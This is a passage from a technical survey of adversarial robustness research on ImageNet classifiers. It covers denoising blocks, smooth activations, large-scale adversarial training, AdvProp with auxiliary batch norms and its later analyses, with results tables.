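At 16/255, the denoising network kept 7.5% accuracy, compared with the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues measured under their longest targeted attack. The choice of target doesn't explain the whole drop, because the optimizer, the number of restarts and the images also differed. The 4/255 rows better isolate the effect of the target. The denoising network assigned images to the attacker's randomly chosen class only 0.4% of the time, but an untargeted attack with the same budget left it wrong on 61.1% of images. It had misclassified about half of those before the attack.

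The advantage of denoising also nearly disappears under untargeted attacks. The denoising network is ahead by 12 images out of 1,000 at the larger budget, and the plain network is ahead by 8 at the smaller one. Differences this small could be due to chance. A sample of this size could also miss a small benefit, but these results don't show that denoising reliably helps.

Qin and colleagues also doubted that 16/255 was a sensible budget, although it had become the norm for ImageNet. An adversarial example should look unchanged to a person, but when they attacked a photograph of a bobsled with this budget, the attack erased the curb beside the track and drew faint objects on the white background. If an attacker can visibly remove and add things, a change in the network's prediction is no longer clearly a mistake. By this reasoning, both the 7.5% and the 42.6% come from a test that was too hard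 to be meaningful, and the results at 4/255 are more informative.

Their own method reached 47.0% at 4/255 with the same ResNet-152 design. It penalizes the network when its loss near a training image departs from a straight-line approximation:

γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x) |

When the loss is close to linear, a few gradient steps are enough to find nearly the worst perturbation. The method needed two PGD steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.

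### Smoother activation functions

Xie and Yuille later made networks smoother too, by a simpler route. Most image classifiers of the time used the activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump harms adversarial training, which uses gradients twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. They replaced ReLU with functions whose slope changes gradually, such as SILU:

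SILU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

"Smooth Adversarial Training" first tested whether smoother gradients helped more in generating attacks or in updating the weights. It kept ReLU in the network and substituted a smooth slope only when computing gradients. ResNet-50 started at 33.0% robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Using the smooth slope only for the attack raised this to 34.5% but lowered clean accuracy by half a point. Using it only for the weight updates raised robust accuracy to 35.8% and also improved clean accuracy. Using it for both gave 36.9%. Replacing ReLU with SILU throughout the network raised robust accuracy to 42.3% and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%, with no additional computation. The 9.3-point gain in robust accuracy was about three times what denoising blocks had added in their own, easier test. However, SILU made adversarial training worse on CIFAR-10,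 so the choice of smooth function can matter.

The largest network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 58.6% robust accuracy and 82.2% clean accuracy, only 1.9 points below the same network with ordinary training. Xie and colleagues measured robustness with 200 steps of PGD. When they raised the perturbation budget to 8/255, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the attack defeated it completely. They did not use denoising blocks, and mentioned them only as an example of gaining robustness through extra computation.

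### Adversarial training on a billion images

Xie later started a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, which tested how far plain adversarial training could go with more data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvXL, keeps the cost down by doing most of the training on small images with weak attacks:

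1. Train on 5.12 billion samples, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with two PGD steps per update.
2. Continue on 38.4 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three steps.
3. Finish on 6.4 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption as encoded by CLIP, a model that links images and text. CLIP's text encoder stays fixed during training.

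The result was 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 59.6% and 78.9% for the best earlier network. Training took about 12 times as much computation as it did for that network. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout training would have taken about 250 times as much. Increasing model size alone helped little on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, where moving from a large to a huge transformer raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. With a dataset ten times larger and longer training, the same change raised it by 2.2 points.

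### ImageNet robustness in 2026

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the usual reference for comparing defenses. It is a public ranking that scores robust models mainly with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Its rules exclude defenses with random components, such as random resizing and padding. As of May 2026, the best ImageNet network in its table of downloadable models had 59.7% robust accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255 and 78.6% clean accuracy. AdvXL, which is not in the table, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under the same attack and budget, on the same number of images.

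Small differences between such figures mean little. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives 62.3% for a network that has 59.6% on RobustBench, because it used 1,000 images instead of 5,000. For the four networks it lists under both PGD and AutoAttack, accuracy is 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack. The 58.6% from *Smooth Adversarial Training* would probably be a few points lower under AutoAttack too.

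Robust models are still less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary versions of the same architectures and found that the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Training at this scale also remains difficult. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the loss oscillated and the network overfitted to the attacks used in training.

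Researchers have also used robust networks in language models that accept images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares several image encoders for these models. On one benchmark, a model with the largest AdvXL encoder scored 73.6 under attack at 4/255, compared with 9.6 for a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. Without an attack, the AdvXL model scored 85.7, compared with 100.3 for the CLIP model.

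A network with high robust accuracy does not necessarily see as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four robust classifiers, generated 1,008 images on which two of them disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images made to have it disagree with another, largely because a person can agree with only one of the two. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people.

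Denoising blocks have largely disappeared from this work. None of the 29 robust ImageNet networks in the RobustBench table has them in its listed architecture. The most similar method there is MeanSparse, which suppresses some of the variation in the features of an already trained network. A Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse scores 58.9%, slightly less than the 59.6% of a Swin-L without it.

Self-attention is now widely used, and every layer of AdvXL's transformer uses it to compute weighted averages much like those of the Gaussian denoising block. This similarity doesn't show that the averaging makes these networks robust. When Wang and colleagues trained a transformer and a modern convolutional network on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network was 1.7 points more robust. The transformer led by 3.7 points only after they enlarged both networks and trained them on 400 million additional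 images.

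## AdvProp: training on adversarial examples to raise ordinary accuracy

AdvProp (short for adversarial propagation) uses adversarial examples as extra training data to make a network more accurate on ordinary photographs and on blurred, noisy or otherwise unusual ones. Unlike random resizing and feature denoising, it is not designed to resist attacks.

Until then, adversarial training had raised clean accuracy only on small datasets such as MNIST, or when researchers added large numbers of unlabeled images.

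In a first trial, Xie and colleagues trained two EfficientNet networks, B3 and B7, on adversarial examples alone for 175 passes through the data, then on clean images for the remaining passes. EfficientNet is a Google family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. B7 finished with 84.8% clean accuracy, 0.3 points above normal training, and B3 with 81.5%, 0.2 points below. A large network could evidently learn something useful about clean images from adversarial examples, but the second phase may have overwritten part of it. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train on both kinds of image at once.

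### The two-domain hypothesis

They suspected that the obstacle was batch norm, a layer that appears throughout most image classifiers of the time. For each feature x, it computes

x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and γ and β are a scale and an offset that the network learns. After training, the layer uses running averages of μ and σ instead of the batch's own values. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images whose features differ, μ and σ describe neither group well.

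Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested this idea in adversarial training for defense. They trained ResNet-152 with the feature denoising recipe, varying the images and the batch norm layers. The attack in this table is targeted PGD with 2,000 steps and a budget of 16 brightness levels.

| Training images | Batch norm layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
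|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | One set | 78.9% | – |
| Adversarial | One set | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Both | One set | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Both | Two sets, tested with the clean set | 79.3% | – |
| Both | Two sets, tested with the adversarial set | 64.4% | 38.3% |

Adding clean images to the adversarial training data cut robust accuracy nearly in half. With a second set of batch norm layers, the same mixture produced a network with two modes that share all weights except those in the batch norm layers. One mode was slightly more accurate on clean images than a normally trained network, and the other was almost as robust as a network trained only on adversarial images.

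Xie and Yuille took this as evidence that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains. They plotted the running means and variances of 20 randomly chosen features and found large differences between the two sets of layers. Group norm, which normalizes each image separately, reached 39.0% robust accuracy on the mixture without a second set. The problem did not arise with a budget of 8 levels, where a network with a single set of batch norm layers stayed robust even when its training included clean images.

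In another experiment, more directly relevant to AdvProp, they took the network trained only on adversarial images and refitted just its batch norm layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Refitting the same layers of a normally trained network on adversarial images gave 0% robust accuracy. Filters learned from adversarial images are therefore quite useful on clean ones, though the refitted adversarial network was still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than a normally trained one.

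### One training step

AdvProp minimizes the sum of two losses, one on clean images and one on adversarial images:

minimize over θ the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on such a mixture in 2014. AdvProp adds an auxiliary batch norm beside each ordinary, or main, one. A training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
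2. Attack the network with PGD while it uses the auxiliary batch norms. This gives an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main batch norms and compute its loss.
4. Pass the adversarial batch through the network with the auxiliary batch norms and compute its loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights. The convolutions and other shared layers learn from both batches, while each set of batch norms learns only from its own.

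The auxiliary batch norms add about 0.5% to B7's parameters during training. The user discards them afterward, so the finished network has the same size and speed as a normally trained one.

### What it scored

Xie and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet and three harder datasets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs, called adversarial because classifiers tend to misclassify them. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each picture and keeps the overall shapes. The table gives results for EfficientNet-B7. The middle column shows results from training on the same mixture of images without auxiliary batch norms.

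| Test | Normal training | Mixed training, one set | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The ImageNet-C score measures errors relative to those of AlexNet, a 2012 network that scores 100. AdvProp improves on normal training by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 6.5, 7.0 and 4.8 points on the other three test sets. The paper's introduction gives gains of 0.8, 9.0, 7.0 and 5.0, not all of which match its tables.

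AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of an even larger network, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the best result without extra data. EfficientNet-B8 narrowly beat a network with 9.4 times as many parameters that had been trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

AdvProp also raised the clean accuracy of ResNets, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it. From a baseline of 79.0%, ResNet-152 lost 2.0 points with adversarial training and gained 0.8 with AdvProp. The corresponding changes for ResNet-50 were a loss of 3.2 points and a gain of 0.4.

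### Choosing the attack strength

The training attack moves each pixel by one brightness level per step. Xie and colleagues tried budgets of 1 to 4 levels, with one step for a budget of 1 and otherwise one step more than the budget. These are the resulting ImageNet accuracies:

| Network | Normal training | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
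| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Small networks do best with the weakest attack. At a budget of 4, AdvProp made B0 slightly less accurate than normal training did. B7 kept improving as the attack got stronger, and reached 85.3% with a budget of 6 and seven attack steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples.

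Many of these differences are tiny. A tenth of a point is 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and Xie and colleagues picked the best budget for each network on the same images they used to report its accuracy. A budget of 1 with a single step is a sensible starting point, because it produced 0.5 points of B7's 0.7-point gain with far less computation. The exact form of the attack matters little. B7 still reached 85.3% without the projection step, which keeps the perturbation within the budget.

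AdvProp works as a form of data augmentation, the practice of altering training images to add variety, so its gains partly overlap with those from other forms. All the networks in the table also used AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of rotations, shears and color changes. Over simpler preprocessing, AutoAugment alone added 0.5 points to B7's accuracy, AdvProp alone added 0.9, and both together added 1.2. On B0, AutoAugment alone did better than AdvProp at a budget of 4.

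### Whether separate statistics are the reason

Most of B7's gain on ImageNet came from mixed training, which reached 85.1% without the auxiliary batch norms. Adding them raised accuracy by only 0.1 point. They mattered more on the harder test sets, where they accounted for 3.1 of the 6.5 points of improvement on ImageNet-C, 4.3 of the 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 1.5 of the 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. On B0, with a perturbation budget of 4, they added 0.9 points on ImageNet, which recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost to mixed training.

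Xie and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks can represent clean and adversarial images in a common way. When they tested the trained networks on clean images, using the auxiliary batch norms instead of the main ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on B0 and 1.9 points on B7. Network design matters as well as size, since ResNet-200, though large, still lost 1.4 points with ordinary adversarial training.

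Each set of batch norms has its own statistics (μ and σ) and its own learned scale and offset (γ and β), so adding a second set changes both. Under the two-domain hypothesis, the benefit comes from the separate statistics. Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, separated the two effects using ordinary augmentation instead of adversarial examples. They sent strongly distorted images through the auxiliary set and mildly altered ones through the main set. On CIFAR-10, this mixture gave 96.1% accuracy with one set of batch norms, 96.1% with only the statistics separate, and 96.3% with both the statistics and the scale and offset separate. When they reserved the main set for unaltered images, which should have matched the test images best, accuracy fell by 1.6 points, probably because the network overfitted to the unaltered images.

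Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, reached the same conclusion with adversarial examples on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets matched AdvProp in both modes. They also found that a network with a single group norm lost its robustness, contrary to what Xie and Yuille had reported. Under the two-domain hypothesis, that network should have stayed robust, because group norm uses no batch statistics. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their attack, which was untargeted and therefore stronger.

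Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed test in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels and measured clean accuracy in the clean mode and robust accuracy under AutoAttack in the adversarial mode.

| What the two modes have separately | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 7.0% |
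| Statistics, scale and offset | 94.9% | 46.2% |
| Scale and offset only | 94.7% | 44.6% |
| Statistics only | 89.2% | 43.0% |

AdvProp aims to raise clean accuracy, and nearly all of that improvement came from the separate scale and offset. Separate statistics improved robust accuracy at this budget, but at a budget of 16 levels they gave only 10.6%, compared with 23.1% for fully separate layers.

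Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's plots. The clean and adversarial statistics came from features that had passed through different scales and offsets, which would make them differ even for identical images. When both used the same scale and offset, the gap nearly disappeared. In a normally trained network, random noise shifted the statistics about as much as an attack of the same size, although the noise barely affected accuracy. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a large gap on ImageNet, but it compares two separately trained networks, so differences in their weights could explain the gap.

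Zhang and colleagues propose that the conflict is between two tasks, being accurate on clean images and being robust, and that the network needs some separate parameters for each. To support this, they gave a network one shared set of batch norms and two separate final layers, and it behaved much like a network with two sets of batch norms. This account fits the evidence better than the original one. It doesn't undermine AdvProp as a method, since a second set of batch norms supplies the separate parameters.

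### Vision transformers

Vision transformers normally use layer norm, which normalizes each image separately, instead of batch norm, so AdvProp does not carry over in its original form. Rebuffi and colleagues adapted it by duplicating the classification token, a learned vector that a transformer processes along with the pieces of the image. The network receives one token with clean images and the other with adversarial ones. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

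The network, ViT-B16, had 82.6% accuracy on ImageNet with normal training and 82.4% with mixed training and no separate parameters. With two tokens it reached 83.6%, and giving the adversarial loss slightly more weight raised this to 83.8%. Duplicating the layer norms' scales and offsets worked equally well but added about 50 times as many parameters. The gain of 1.1 points is larger than AdvProp's on B7, and the DeepMind team that found it shares no authors with AdvProp. The team also found gains on seven other datasets, including CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 94.6% to 97.1%.

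At a budget of 4/255, training with two versions of a one-step attack left clean accuracy more than a point below that of normal training, while two steps were enough for the full benefit. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that the network learned to resist the one-step perturbations so easily that they stopped being useful as training data.

Pyramid Adversarial Training, which Charles Herrmann and colleagues developed for vision transformers, perturbs an image at several scales at once, from single pixels to large patches, and shares all parameters between clean and adversarial images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B16, it reached 83.1% on ImageNet and averaged 58.9% over ImageNet and seven variants of it, compared with 55.8% for normal training. A blend of Rebuffi and colleagues' two tokens averaged 61.2%. With two tokens, the pyramid attack did no better than their standard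 attack (60.5% and 60.6%), so the separate parameters seem to matter more than the shape of the perturbation.

### Whether the finished network resists attacks

Xie and colleagues do not report testing the finished AdvProp networks against attacks. There is little reason to expect the networks to resist them, because the main batch norms process only clean images during training, and the user discards the auxiliary ones that process adversarial images.

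Measurements on similar networks confirm this. In clean mode, Rebuffi and colleagues' transformers kept between 0% and 0.02% accuracy under a 40-step untargeted attack at 4/255, and Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 0.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Neither team attacked the EfficientNets that Xie and colleagues released, but those networks also combine shared weights with separate parameters for clean images. AdvProp should therefore not count as a defense. Its improvements on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A concern accidental corruption and difficult scenes, not deliberate attacks.

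Keeping the adversarial mode would give some protection but lower clean accuracy. In that mode, Rebuffi and colleagues' two-token transformer had 49.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.7%. A deployed network also cannot switch to the right mode for each image because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* notes, it has no information about which images are adversarial. Blending the two tokens avoids the switch and gives intermediate clean and robust accuracy.

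### Fast AdvProp

With an attack of K steps, AdvProp takes K + 2 times as much computation as normal training: K passes to build the adversarial images, one to train on them and one to train on the clean images. The default of five steps makes it seven times as expensive. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, with Yuille and Xie among the authors, reduced this to the cost of normal training through three changes:

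1. Attack only 20% of the images in each batch and leave the rest clean.
2. Use a single attack step from a random starting point, and use the same pass through the network to compute gradients for both the attack and the weights.
3. Train for 87 passes through the data instead of 105, to make up for the remaining extra work.

When the gradients were reused, accuracy on the adversarial training images unexpectedly rose to 88.0%, above the 73.3% on clean ones, because batch norm leaked information between images in the same batch. Mei and colleagues fixed the leak by shuffling the adversarial images across processors before training on them. They also halved the weight of the attacked images, which pass through the network twice, and rescaled the gradients so that all layers learned at similar speeds. Without these last two adjustments, ResNet-50 was no more accurate than with normal training.

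| ResNet-50 | Relative cost | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1× | 76.2% | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps | 7× | 77.0% | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, one step | 3× | 77.5% | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, five steps, shortened training | 1× | 66.8% | 66.2 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 56.4 |

Fast AdvProp keeps less than half of the full method's gain on ImageNet and about a third on ImageNet-C. With ResNet-101, it didn't raise ImageNet accuracy but improved the ImageNet-C score by 3.0 points. In object detection, it made no difference on ordinary images but improved results on corrupted ones by 1.4 points.

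If three times the normal computation is available, one-step AdvProp looks like the better choice, since it has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table. It did not fail in the way Rebuffi and colleagues saw with one-step attacks, perhaps because they used a larger attack budget and a transformer. However, the table has no row for normal training with three or seven times the computation, so it does not show how much of AdvProp's advantage longer normal training could match.

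### From defense to use in Xie's thesis

Xie's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Representation Learning and Beyond*, which Yuille supervised, covers attacks in its first part, defenses in its second, and AdvProp alone in its third. Random resizing and padding has no chapter as a defense, but it appears in the first part as the input diversity attack. The second part begins with feature denoising and ends with the study of clean and adversarial batch norms, which AdvProp uses for a different purpose in the third part.

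Xie presents AdvProp as evidence that adversarial examples have value outside security, and proposes more broadly that networks should learn from "hard" data, meaning inputs on which they usually fail. Another kind of hard data is a picture that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, which Xie, Yuille and others had used to train networks to rely on both cues. Xie also argues that adversarial examples could be a more general form of augmentation than flipping, because they exist for almost every task, including language, while flipping only makes sense for images. The thesis's experiments are all in computer vision. Its final chapter lists robustness comparable to human perception as an open challenge.
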